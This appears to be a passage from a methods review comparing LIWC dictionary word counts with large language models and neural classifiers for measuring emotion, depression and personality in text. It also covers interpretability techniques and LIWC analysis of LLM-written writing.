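| Writer's health literacy | .67 | .80 | .79 |

The first three tasks used specialized dictionaries, and the last three used LIWC with some extra training. GPT-4o beat the dictionaries on every task and roughly matched BERT, without needing thousands of labeled examples.

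A model with a high AUC can still make many mistakes when the quality it detects is rare. At the best cutoff, GPT-4o with its best prompt found only 42 percent of the empathetic sentences, and 69 percent of the sentences it flagged were not empathetic. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 720 sentences, only about 12 of them empathetic, so the difference between AUCs of .92 and .94 means little.

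LLMs don't always win. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, had ChatGPT look for moral language in 2,983 social media posts. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In labeling the moral values expressed in posts, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored .22 with instructions alone, below LIWC's .27. Without examples, it labeled far too many posts as moral. A few examples in the prompt raised its score to .32, and fine-tuning raised it to .53, ahead of a fine-tuned BERT model at .48. A current model would probably do better. Trained people disagree a good deal about which moral values a post expresses, which limits how well any method can score.

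Word lists do best when the task is close to identifying a topic. Low and colleagues tested whether programs could tell posts in one Reddit support forum, such as those for grief or eating disorders, from posts in others. A model using LIWC-22 scores had an average AUC of .80 after training on 100 posts and .90 after 4,000. GPT-4o reached .91 with no training posts. Its main advantage here was that it didn't require collecting and labeling thousands of examples.

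### Agreeing with readers and knowing the writer

Nearly all these tests measure whether a program agrees with people who read the text. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that GPT can detect what a writer feels, which is what matters to the researcher with the thousand diarists.

In the *Information Systems Research* table, GPT-4o beat the dictionaries by more than .2 on the first three tasks, where readers supplied the labels. On the last three, where the labels came from surveys of the writers, its lead was between .05 and .18, and it was smallest for anxiety. Differences between the texts may explain some of the drop, but another reason may be that even a good reader cannot fully detect a writer's anxiety from the text.

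A rough calculation shows that a model can match readers' ratings well and still predict writers' feelings poorly. In Sun's study of everyday speech, assistants' ratings correlated at .37 with the positive emotion that students reported. Suppose diary readers do equally well, and that an LLM's ratings correlate at .77 with the readers' and contain no further information about the diarists' feelings. The LLM's correlation with those feelings would then be .77 × .37, or .28. A dictionary that correlates at .30 with the readers would likewise get .11. The LLM would do much better than the dictionary but still account for only 8 percent of the variance in how people feel.

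Readers also differ in how they judge texts. In the *Information Systems Research* study, 571 untrained people labeled texts and matched the expert labels 66 percent of the time. People with higher emotional intelligence were worse at spotting empathy, apparently because they mistook apologies and thanks for it. A program that matches "human judgment" therefore matches the judgment of particular people. Abdurahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels matched those of individualistic annotators more closely than those of collectivist ones, so it may represent some readers better than others.

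### Repeatability against accuracy

Over short periods, LLMs come close to LIWC's perfect repeatability. When Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, on tweets in eight African languages, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of .93 to .99. They note that other researchers have found lower agreement between runs several months apart.

New model versions are a bigger problem. On English tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's labels better than GPT-4 did (F1 of .685 against .633), because GPT-4 more often labeled neutral tweets positive or negative. If the researcher scored the January diaries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June diaries with GPT-4, the diarists might seem to have become more emotional. The researcher could rescore all the diaries with one LIWC dictionary, but nobody outside a company can rescore them with a model the company has withdrawn.

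The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In the *Information Systems Research* study, GPT-4o found 25 percent of the empathetic sentences when the prompt included a few examples, and three-quarters of the sentences it flagged were empathetic. When the prompt had it criticize and revise its own answers, it found 42 percent, but only 12 percent of the sentences it flagged were empathetic. These figures are uncertain because there were so few empathetic sentences, but two laboratories using these prompts would report very different amounts of empathy in the same calls. Telling GPT-4o to act as an expert with "superior cognitive abilities" slightly raised its AUC for resilience, from .949 to .954. Researchers who try many such phrases and report the best one are fitting the prompt to their test data, much as they might fit a word list.

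A dictionary gives the same score on every run, while an LLM's ratings may vary slightly. But a rating that correlates at .77 with readers' judgments is still far more accurate than a dictionary score that correlates at .30. Repeatability matters most when somebody needs to check the work. Researchers can get much of it from an LLM by saving the prompt, the exact model version and every rating, or by using a model they can download and keep.

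An LLM's errors are harder to explain than LIWC's. Pury could trace the false anger in the pager messages to a single word. An LLM would be less likely to mistake a reboot notice for anger, but if it did, there would be no list of counted words to check for the cause. The model can write an explanation on request, but Low and colleagues caution that a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

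Cost is rarely the deciding factor in small studies. In the *Information Systems Research* study, labeling 3,000 texts cost $3.35 with GPT-4o and about $300 with human labelers. At the GPT-4o rate, labeling one entry from each of the thousand diarists would cost about a dollar, but labeling the billion tweets in the county well-being study would cost over a million. LIWC could score those tweets on the researcher's own computer.

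Privacy can be a stronger reason to avoid a commercial LLM, because using one means sending the texts to a company. Low and colleagues sent public Reddit posts to OpenAI and Google, but they analyzed conversations from a crisis line on their own machines with Gemma, a small Google model that anyone can download. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an AUC of .82, the same as LIWC reached after training on 4,000 conversations, while the 2-billion-parameter version reached only .61. The researcher studying the diaries faces the same choice, though downloadable models have improved since then.

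### Testing a rater like a questionnaire

Low and colleagues propose borrowing tests used for questionnaires, including whether a measure gives similar results a week later, whether a reworded version agrees with it, and whether it correlates more with related measures than with unrelated ones. Few studies of LLM ratings report all of these. LIWC trivially passes the first test if the text is the same, but its weak links to reported feelings show that this is little evidence it would pass the others.

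One test they describe applies equally well to every method. Researchers randomly assign people to a relaxing or a stressful task, then have everyone write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score should be higher after the stressful task. This tests whether a change in the writer changes the score, which measuring agreement with readers does not. The test would work best if neither group mentioned the task, since a program could otherwise succeed by recognizing the topic.

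### Combining the methods

Low and colleagues also tested the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which GPT-4 Turbo drafted and clinicians checked. It covers 49 risk factors, such as hopelessness. On the Reddit task, a model trained on 4,000 posts with this lexicon had an AUC of .93, slightly ahead of LIWC-22 (.90) and GPT-4o (.91). The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because GPT-4o was given no training posts. But the lexicon's scores are repeatable, anyone can inspect the word list, and the posts never have to leave the researcher's computer.

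The clinicians also picked the most typical expressions of each problem. Models using the new lexicon recognized 98 percent of these on average, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for LIWC-22. The test favored the lexicon because the test words came from it. Low and colleagues still conclude that an existing dictionary such as LIWC is rarely the best choice for detecting one specific problem, and that researchers should build their own.

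LLMs can also rate words instead of sorting them into lists. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* reports GPT's estimates of how familiar German words are. These estimates correlated with four sets of human ratings at .41 to .67, while the human sets correlated with one another at .33 to .76, so GPT's estimates matched human ratings about as well as the human ratings matched one another. Once researchers publish such ratings, anyone can average them over the words of a text and get the same result. The average still ignores context, so it has most of the same problems as word counts.

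Embeddings can help a word list match other wordings of its phrases. A lexicon that contains "suicide attempt" misses "attempted suicide." Low and colleagues converted both the listed phrases and the clauses of each text into embeddings and used the similarity of the closest match as the score. On the crisis line conversations, this reached an AUC of .82 with no training, as good as a model trained on LIWC scores from 4,000 conversations. The researcher can still see which clause matched which phrase, but the method still handles words like "not" and "slightly" poorly.

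Abdurahman and colleagues tested a similar method that replaces the word list with an established psychological questionnaire and uses a small language model to measure how close an essay is in meaning to each item. This method inferred writers' values and attitudes better than ChatGPT did when ChatGPT estimated the final score directly. When ChatGPT instead answered the questionnaire item by item and the researchers combined the answers, the two methods did about equally well on essays about everyday life.

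Eichstaedt and colleagues recommend combining LIWC with topic models, using LIWC's categories for a quick overview and the topics to explain the results. Because topic models usually leave out function words, Eichstaedt and colleagues also suggest adding the 200 most common words as separate measures. Some researchers add LIWC scores to the output of neural networks. For the thousand diaries, one inexpensive option is to run LIWC on everything, have an LLM rate the same entries, and read those where the two disagree most.

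## LIWC as a baseline for explaining what neural models predict

Suppose the researcher with the thousand diarists trains a neural network to recognize depression, and it gives one diarist an 83 percent probability of being depressed. Her doctor wants to know why. The network turned her entries into a list of perhaps 768 numbers, multiplied each by a weight, and added the results. Anyone can print out the numbers and weights, but the numbers are unlabeled, and each depends on every word she wrote. A regression on LIWC scores also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs have names such as "sadness" and "health," so the doctor can see which ones raised the total.

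Researchers use LIWC in four ways to make sense of such a network:

| Use of LIWC | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rival model trained on LIWC scores alone | How well word counts predict depression | Whether the network relies on the same words |
| Extra inputs to the network | Whether word counts add to what the network already has | Why they help |
| Surrogate, a readable model fitted to the network's verdicts | How closely word counts can imitate the network | Whether the network responds to those words or to something that goes with them |
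| Probe, a model that predicts LIWC scores from the network's internal numbers | Whether the network holds that information | Whether its verdicts depend on it |

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to people, without being faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its prediction. LIWC's category names make plausible explanations easy to produce. Suppose a network that predicts depression from diaries has learned only that people who mention lorazepam are usually depressed. LIWC may not recognize the drug's name, but people who take it may also write more about themselves, so "I" words will correlate with the network's predictions. A researcher might then report that the network detects self-focus, although deleting every "I" from the diaries would not change any of its predictions.

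### A simple rival

*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) compared a LIWC model with three neural models on recordings of 1,108 primary care visits. Of the patients, 253 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depression symptoms. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a model's average precision as it finds more of these patients. Guessing would score about .23, their share of the sample.

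| Method | Both speakers | Patient only | Provider only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, an LLM given only instructions | .510 | .483 | .476 |
| LIWC-22 scores and a regression | .500 | .278 | .255 |
| Sentence embeddings and a regression | .458 | .425 | .431 |
| ModernBERT, a fine-tuned network | .394 | not tested | not tested |

On whole conversations, LIWC word counts nearly matched the LLM and clearly beat ModernBERT. Without the LIWC result, ModernBERT's score of .394 might have looked respectable for a hard task. Researchers have little reason to use an uninterpretable model that does worse than an interpretable one.

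The near-tie with GPT-OSS doesn't mean that GPT-OSS relies on the same words. At the cutoffs the researchers used, the LIWC model found about 173 of the 253 depressed patients and GPT-OSS found about 187, but as few as 107 patients could have been found by both.

The LIWC model did little better than guessing when it had only one speaker's words. Chen and colleagues think the two speakers' signals are additive, since the providers also used more "I" words when the patient was depressed. Their table of averages puts patients' positive tone words at about 13 percent of all words and affect words at about 4 percent. Affect includes positive tone, so at least one figure must be wrong. An error in the single-speaker scores could also explain some of the drop in performance.

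Even the readable model can be hard to interpret. Its weights for sadness and mental health words raised the predicted likelihood of depression, as expected, but its weight for all-or-nothing words such as "always" lowered it, the opposite of what Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found in online forums. When categories overlap, a regression may give one a negative weight to correct for words that another has already counted. In that case, the weight is weak evidence of how depressed people talk.

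### Adding LIWC to a neural model

If a network gets better when a researcher adds LIWC scores to its inputs, the psychological content of the categories is only one possible reason. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, designed an experiment to separate the possibilities. One of the researchers is Ryan Boyd, the first author of the LIWC-22 manual. They used five collections of recorded speech:

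| Corpus | Language and setting | People | Labeled depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, interview with a virtual interviewer | 189 | 56 |
| E-DAIC | English, the same kind of interview | 275 | 66 |
| EATD | Chinese, short speaking tasks | 162 | 30 |
| MODMA | Chinese, speech recorded in a clinical study | 52 | 23 |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 99 | 85 |

The labels came from different questionnaires, clinical ratings and diagnoses, so Yeh and colleagues trained and tested separate classifiers for each corpus. They started with two sets of neural features. One combined numbers from a speech model, 91 more numbers derived from those, and sentence embeddings of the transcript. The other came from WhiSPA, a speech model already trained to capture some of the meaning and psychological content of speech. They then added either the real LIWC scores or one of three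 substitutes.

The rotated version mixes the categories into new columns. With only anxiety and sadness, for example, the new columns might be .7 × anxiety + .7 × sadness and .7 × anxiety − .7 × sadness. Together they hold the same information as the originals, but neither has a name. A linear classifier can undo the mixing by adjusting its weights, and this doesn't change the usual penalty on large weights, which depends on the sum of their squares. In theory, a pure rotation should therefore make no difference to such a classifier, and any gap between the two versions probably comes from details such as how the program rescales the columns. The researchers also warn that a gap would not show that the named categories have special predictive meaning.

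The shuffled version gives the depression classifier somebody else's LIWC scores for each person. It preserves the links between categories, so profiles with many sadness words still have many negative emotion words. The random version draws each column separately from the values seen in that corpus. If most people score zero on death words, most of the random values are zero too, but drawing the columns separately removes the links between categories as well as the link to the person. If real LIWC scores did no better than these two versions, any gain would have to come from something other than what the person said.

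### Macro-F1 and the results

Yeh and colleagues scored the classifiers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed people and for the others. F1 combines precision and recall. Averaging the two scores prevents a classifier from doing well by ignoring the smaller group. In PDCH, a classifier that called everybody depressed would be right for 86 percent of people, but its macro-F1 would be only .46, the average of .92 for the depressed group and 0 for the others. Across eight kinds of classifier, sentence embeddings averaged .459 on PDCH, no better than calling everybody depressed.

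For the main results, the researchers averaged two linear classifiers over 50 rounds of testing per corpus and then averaged the five corpora. Each figure is the macro-F1 with real LIWC scores minus the macro-F1 with the alternative:

| Real LIWC scores compared with | First base | WhiSPA base |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC scores | +.002 | −.008 |
| Rotated scores | +.009 | +.024 |
| Shuffled scores | +.008 | −.001 |
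| Random scores | +.006 | −.003 |

LIWC made almost no difference to the first base and slightly hurt the second. With the first base, real scores beat shuffled scores in all five corpora, by .003 to .013. Most of that margin arose because the shuffled scores lowered macro-F1 by about .006 compared with adding nothing. The real scores raised it by .002.

None of the eight comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but this was certain before the researchers collected any results. They treated each corpus as one observation and asked how often chance would produce differences as consistent as the ones they saw. If LIWC makes no difference, each of the five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵, or 32, equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible p-value is

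2 / 32 = .0625

The comparison of real with shuffled scores on the first base reached exactly this value, as did the comparison of real with random scores. Even if all eight comparisons had reached it, none would have met the 5 percent standard after correction. With nine corpora, a comparison that came out the same way in all of them would have a p-value of .004 and would pass the correction regardless of the results of the other seven comparisons.

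The size of the differences is therefore more informative than their significance. Yeh and colleagues repeated the procedure with sentence embeddings in place of LIWC to test whether it could detect a useful addition. Real embeddings beat shuffled ones by .082, about ten times LIWC's margin on the first base, but this difference was not significant either.

The comparison favors the embeddings because the researchers added them to a baseline that had only speech features, but added LIWC to one that already included the wording of the transcript. Adding LIWC to the speech features alone would be a fairer test. The experiment supports the conclusion that LIWC adds little once a model has sentence embeddings, but not that LIWC contains little information about depression. The researchers acknowledge this, and also note that the five corpora are small and varied and that the two English ones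 are closely related. Their method averages everything a person said into one list of numbers, which loses the order of turns and the pauses, and they don't extend the conclusion to networks fine-tuned for the task.

### LIWC as a description

Yeh and colleagues still recommend LIWC for describing a particular corpus in readable terms. In the two English corpora, depressed participants used more anxiety words (by .64 and .60 standard deviations), more health words (.49 and .54) and more "I" words (.36 and .32). In the Chinese corpora, the differences for "I" were −.06, −.18 and .02. Depressed speakers used many more negations in EATD and MODMA but hardly more in PDCH. Some of this variation may come from the dictionaries, since the English one covered nearly 96 percent of the words and the Chinese one covered 72 to 83 percent.

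Such figures can look more solid than they are. In EATD, only one of the 30 depressed participants and none of the 132 others used any death words, yet this produced a difference of .43 standard deviations, large enough to sound clinically important. Combining categories can also hide a pattern. The researchers grouped "I" and "we" words under self-focus. In DAIC-WOZ, depressed participants used more "I" words (by .36 standard deviations) but fewer "we" words (by .17), so the combined difference was only .10. These are differences between the people in each corpus, and the classifiers may be responding to something else.

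### Personality from life stories

Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, found a larger gain from adding word lists to a neural model. They used life-story interviews with 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area, all of whom had completed a long personality questionnaire. Their system takes as input an embedding of the transcript from Mistral-7B, an LLM that anyone can download, along with 65 LIWC scores and 10 scores from the NRC lexicon, a list of words that people associate with emotions. It learns to tell high from low scorers on the six narrower traits, or facets, that make up each Big Five trait, then combines the six into one prediction.

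The table gives R², the share of the variance in a trait that the model predicted among 266 people it had not trained on. The last column gives R² for a separate, much simpler model, a support vector regression on the same 75 word-list scores.

| Trait | FACET, embedding only | FACET, word lists only | FACET, both | Simple model, word lists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .319 | .129 | .328 | .134 |
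| Conscientiousness | .109 | .048 | .180 | .097 |
| Extraversion | .178 | .101 | .154 | .156 |
| Agreeableness | .005 | .014 | .065 | .037 |
| Neuroticism | .010 | .005 | .008 | .027 |

Adding the word lists to the embedding raised the average R² from .124 to .147. Nearly all of the gain came from conscientiousness and agreeableness, and predictions of extraversion got worse. With 266 people, an R² of .18 has a margin of error of about .08 either way. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than that, but Arumugam and colleagues used one split of the data and one random starting point and ran no significance tests. They regard differences of a few hundredths as only indicative.

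They also had no shuffled control. The system with both inputs is larger than the one with a single input, so part of the change could come from its size or from luck in training. Because they entered the LIWC and NRC scores together, nobody can tell how much LIWC contributed.

The simple model did better than FACET's word-list version on all five traits, and it matched or beat the full system on extraversion and neuroticism. FACET has a clear advantage on openness, at .328 against .134. In one variant, the system learned how much weight to give the embedding and the word lists for each person. This variant predicted openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness less well than simply joining the two inputs, which weakens the case for using its weights to explain which input mattered.

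A baseline can also be unfairly weak. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built the system in *PsyAttention* to combine psychological features, of which they counted more than 900, without letting them interfere with one another. When Arumugam and colleagues adapted it to their data, it did worse on every trait than guessing the average. The original system classified high and low scorers, and its failure at a different task on a small dataset may have more to do with the adaptation than with the original idea.

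### A readable copy of the model

A surrogate uses the same kind of regression as a rival model but has a different target. The rival learns to predict who is depressed, and the surrogate learns to predict what the network will say, including its mistakes. Researchers can measure its faithfulness on new texts as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between network and surrogate) / (sum of squared gaps between network and its own average)

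A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network's scores exactly. If a LIWC surrogate for the diary network reaches .30, it doesn't capture the other 70 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and an explanation based on the surrogate would leave out most of what the network does.

R² can be much higher when the surrogate has the same inputs as the model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an LLM wrote surrogates for 32 models predicting outcomes such as death, using only the models' answers to its queries. The surrogates' predictions differed from the models' by .126 in log-odds on average, about the difference between a 50 and a 53 percent risk. Neural networks were the hardest to copy, but the average R² was at least .92 for every model. A LIWC surrogate for a neural text model has less information than the model,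 because the model reads the words in order and the surrogate gets only the percentage of words in each category.

Even a surrogate with a high R² could rely on the wrong words, as in the lorazepam example. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing the inputs themselves. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes fitting a regression to an LLM's answers about many simulated patients. A researcher can vary one factor in these cases and keep the others the same, so a change in the answer must come from that factor. The equivalent for LIWC would be many versions of one diary entry that differ only in their use of "I."

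Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, built readable models of GPT-4 from words and phrases instead of LIWC categories. About 955 people wrote a paragraph or more on whether they had been depressed. GPT-4 quoted the passages that showed each PHQ-9 symptom, rated those symptoms, and then estimated the ones the writer hadn't mentioned. Its total scores correlated at .70 with the writers' own questionnaire scores and at about .81 with two experts' ratings of the same essays.

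Ganesan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted GPT-4's ratings of symptoms a writer hadn't mentioned from its ratings of those the writer had. When a writer didn't mention low mood, GPT-4 inferred it mainly from loss of interest, which had a weight of .60. Of 17 words and phrases that GPT-4 tended to quote, 10 correlated with its total scores. Of those it tended not to quote, only "it" correlated with them, at .09. They conclude that GPT-4 bases its scores mostly on the passages it quotes.

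That is probably right, since GPT-4 had to quote before it scored, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Everyone was writing about depression, so the essays of severely depressed people would contain "have been depressed" and "low" no matter how GPT-4 arrived at its scores. A stronger test would be to remove the quoted passages and ask for a new score. If the total hardly changed, GPT-4 would have been using the rest of the essay too.

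### Looking for categories inside the model

Probes test whether a network's internal numbers contain a piece of information, usually by fitting a linear model to them. If a probe can recover the percentage of sadness words from an embedding, the embedding evidently already contains it, which might explain why adding LIWC scores doesn't help.

Yeh and colleagues tried this with their neural bases and got a negative average R² for every corpus, so the probe did worse than guessing each category's average. The bases may still contain the information. One of them had 1,792 numbers per person, and even the largest corpus left only 220 people to train on, so the probe could easily have fit noise. The researchers also fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights in advance. They describe the result as a limit of this particular probe.

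A probe can also score well by memorizing chance patterns in the data. To check for this, researchers compute a selectivity score, usually the probe's performance on the real target minus its performance on a meaningless one, such as scrambled labels. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports both selectivity and raw R² for probes that recover psychological properties of words from each layer of several language models. Those properties come from a database of ratings and other word norms, but the same control would work for LIWC categories.

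Even a successful, selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six language models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Probes of the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Similarly, a depression classifier might represent sadness words accurately while its prediction depends on the length of the entry. Intervening on internal states can show whether a model uses them. To find out which states mattered, Laubrock copied them from one version of a model into another and checked whether the answers changed.

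Sparse autoencoders are an alternative to choosing categories in advance. These networks represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a long list. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) describes training one on an LLM's internal states after the LLM has processed people's open-ended answers, so that the features also predict those people's PHQ-9 scores. The features come from the model itself, but researchers have to work out what each one means. LIWC categories already have names, but their connection to the model is uncertain. Researchers could suggest names for the features by correlating them with LIWC categories, but each name would be only a guess until changing the matching words in a text also changed the feature.

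### Words that moved the verdict

Attribution methods assign each word in a text a share of the model's score. *More Than Words* (2021) explains two common ones, SHAP and integrated gradients. In both, the word scores and a starting value add up to the model's score. SHAP estimates how much the score changes when a word is added to different combinations of the other words. Integrated gradients tracks how the score changes between a neutral reference text and the real one. Researchers can then sort the influential words into LIWC categories.

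Suppose the diarist wrote "I cried and took my lorazepam," and the method gives "lorazepam" 1.1 points of log-odds, "cried" .5, "I" .1 and the other words nothing. LIWC's sadness category, which includes "cried," accounts for .5 of the 1.7 points. The 1.1 points for "lorazepam," or 65 percent of the total, may fall outside every relevant category. The researcher can report this as the part of the prediction that LIWC can't describe, which a table of correlations would not show. The categories' shares can't be added up, because "cried" belongs to ten of them.

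Attributions also contain errors. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) warns that word scores are reliable only when the reference text is suitable. Two researchers who choose different reference texts could credit different LIWC categories for the same prediction. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* uses two explanation methods to find the word categories its models rely on. One is LIME, which removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. If two such methods disagree about a category, neither is a safe basis for an explanation.

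An LLM can also explain its verdict in words, but LIWC is often a poor check on those explanations. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compares an LLM's ratings of daily texts with the matching LIWC categories. The rank correlations were .79 for social references and .72 for work, but only .28 for self-focus and .08 for anxiety. Averaging each person's texts over 15 days did not raise the correlation for anxiety, which was −.02. So if an LLM calls a diarist depressed because she "sounds anxious," a low LIWC anxiety score neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. Either measure could be wrong, and comparing both with the diarist's own ratings would help to show which.

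Direct comparisons between LIWC and these newer kinds of explanation seem to be scarce. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had an LLM score readable features of the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews. They published those scores, their model's weights and the LIWC results, so other researchers can now check which set of features predicts depression better in the same people.

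### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison between LIWC and a neural network uses the same people, texts and amount of tuning for both, and tests them on people neither has seen. It should include a model that uses only how much each person wrote, since the LIWC model and the network may both be detecting little else. If adding LIWC scores improves the network, the researcher should repeat the test with shuffled scores and several random starting points. When comparing LIWC's 100 or so categories with embeddings as a readable summary, it would also help to try 100 random word groups. If those groups reproduce the network's predictions equally well, the psychological labels don't explain LIWC's performance.

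Explaining the network's predictions also requires changing the texts. Suppose the surrogate relies heavily on "I" words. Diarists often leave out "I", so the researcher can change "I walked the dog" to "Walked the dog" in 200 entries without making them look strange, and record how much the network's log-odds change. The clipped style might itself affect the network, so the researcher should also remove the same number of other small words from a second copy of the entries, as in "I walked dog." If removing "I" lowers the log-odds no more than removing "the" does, the network is not responding to self-focus, even if "I" words correlate strongly with its predictions.

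## Using LIWC to describe text written by language models

LIWC can also score text written by a language model. Researchers collect human and model responses to the same prompts to keep topic and genre similar. They then run both sets through the same version of LIWC and compare the category scores.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) used this design on donation appeals. An LLM competed with academically trained writers in one study and with lay writers in another, and the appeals averaged 30 to 39 words. The table gives the difference between the LLM's average score and the human average, in standard deviations:

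| LIWC measure | LLM against trained writers | LLM against lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | +1.22 | +1.03 |
| Affect | +1.11 | +1.02 |
| Moral language | +0.86 | +1.09 |
| Analytic | +0.48 | +0.35 |
| Authentic | −0.35 | −0.40 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a random LLM appeal would have a more positive tone than a random appeal by a trained writer about 81 percent of the time. The difference in coverage, the share of words found in the LIWC dictionary, was larger. In the first study, coverage was 1.90 standard deviations lower for the LLM's appeals, probably because the LLM chose less common words. The LLM's appeals also outperformed the human ones, but this comparison doesn't establish that their tone was the reason.

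*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that LLMs also raise Analytic scores when they write or edit essays. The LLM essays used more emotional language too, although people's emotional writing tends to score low on Analytic. This is probably because people more often argued from personal experience, which requires pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which lower the score, while the LLM essays relied on statistics, logic and expert opinion. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) didn't use LIWC, but it found that ChatGPT favored nouns over verbs. This would also tend to raise Analytic scores, because nouns bring articles and prepositions with them.

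Some differences between human and model writing do not hold across tasks. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared six LLMs with human writers in English and Arabic. On the Dale-Chall formula, which rates a text as harder when it has more unfamiliar words and longer sentences, the human texts averaged 8.5 and several models scored 1.0 or less. Those models used very common words, whereas the donation appeals seem to have used rarer ones.

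### Imitating Wordsworth and Trump

Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked three models to imitate Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each prompt was one sentence that named the author and a topic. Every model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician, matching the number of real texts. The table gives some of the median LIWC-22 scores:

| Author and score | Real texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
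|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordsworth, Tone | 62.75 | 85.02 | 61.14 | 85.43 |
| Whitman, Tone | 51.47 | 65.81 | 45.29 | 71.91 |
| Trump, Tone | 20.23 | 75.77 | 3.20 | 33.54 |
| Obama, Tone | 20.23 | 96.74 | 88.66 | 78.39 |
| Wordsworth, Analytic | 79.10 | 89.52 | 83.27 | 86.19 |
| Trump, Analytic | 63.53 | 45.12 | 39.70 | 67.11 |
| Wordsworth, Authentic | 25.70 | 80.70 | 77.65 | 91.47 |

In Alsadhan's published figures, Analytic was significantly higher than in the real texts in six of the 12 combinations of author and model, and significantly lower in five. Tone was higher in nine and lower in two. These figures don't support Alsadhan's conclusion that the models' texts had higher Analytic scores across the board, and only partly support the conclusion that they had a consistent bias toward positive Tone. The companies have since replaced all three models, so even the part of the pattern that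 the figures do support may not hold for their successors.

The real tweets by Trump and Obama have exactly the same median Tone, 20.23, probably because LIWC gives that score to any text with no tone words. The real tweets averaged only 15 to 18 words, so many may have had none. If so, GPT-4o's 96.74 for Obama mainly shows that its tweets usually contained a positive word and his often didn't. The topics may also have differed, since all the generated tweets were about economics or healthcare and the real ones probably covered a wider range.

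Claude's imitations of Wordsworth get far higher Authentic scores than Wordsworth's own work, but this doesn't show that they are more authentic. The models may have imitated his best-known first-person poems about nature, and a personal style raises the score whoever writes the text.

The imitations also varied less than the originals. The middle half of Whitman's poems spans 52 points on Tone, compared with 34 for Gemini's imitations. Both medians are near the middle of the scale, so the compression at the ends of the scale can't explain the difference.

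### Giving a model a personality

In a persona study, researchers tell a model what personality to have and check whether its word use changes as a person's would. An early example, *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. The prompt gave the model one side of each Big Five trait, such as "introverted" or "neurotic." Each model played ten personas for each of the 32 combinations, or 320 in total. Every persona filled in a personality questionnaire and wrote an 800-word personal story, and was told not to mention its traits.

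Jiang and colleagues then correlated the assigned traits with 81 LIWC-22 categories and did the same for essays by 2,467 people who had rated their own personalities. The table shows how many of the links in the human essays also appeared in the models' stories:

| Trait | Links in human essays | Also in GPT-3.5 | Also in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
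| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |

GPT-4 reproduced 66 of the 135 links between words and personality found in the human essays, and GPT-3.5 reproduced 42. But these counts are a poor measure of how closely the models imitate people. A correlation of about .04 is statistically significant in 2,467 essays, while 320 stories require about .11. Many of the human links are probably weaker than .11, since words and personality usually correlate weakly. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore miss many of them, and one that exaggerated every trait would match more.

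The prompt is the most natural explanation for the matches. Neurotic characters worry a lot in the human writing that trained the models, so a model playing one will produce words like "worry" and "afraid." Also, 97 percent of GPT-3.5's stories and 32 percent of GPT-4's mentioned the assigned traits despite instructions not to, so LIWC may sometimes have counted words that came straight from the prompt. The personas' questionnaire answers agreed closely with their assigned traits, but the same prompt produced both the answers and the stories. In people, agreement between a questionnaire and an essay is evidence of a trait that exists apart from both.

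In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), a model wrote a life story from each of a set of real people's personality profiles, and the researchers recovered the personality scores from the story alone with a correlation of .75. In the Facebook study by Eichstaedt and colleagues, LIWC scores from people's own posts predicted their personality with a correlation of only .28. The generated stories contain more information about the questionnaire than people's own writing does because they were based on it. Still, nine of ten content features in the stories correlated with the same features in the participants' conversations.

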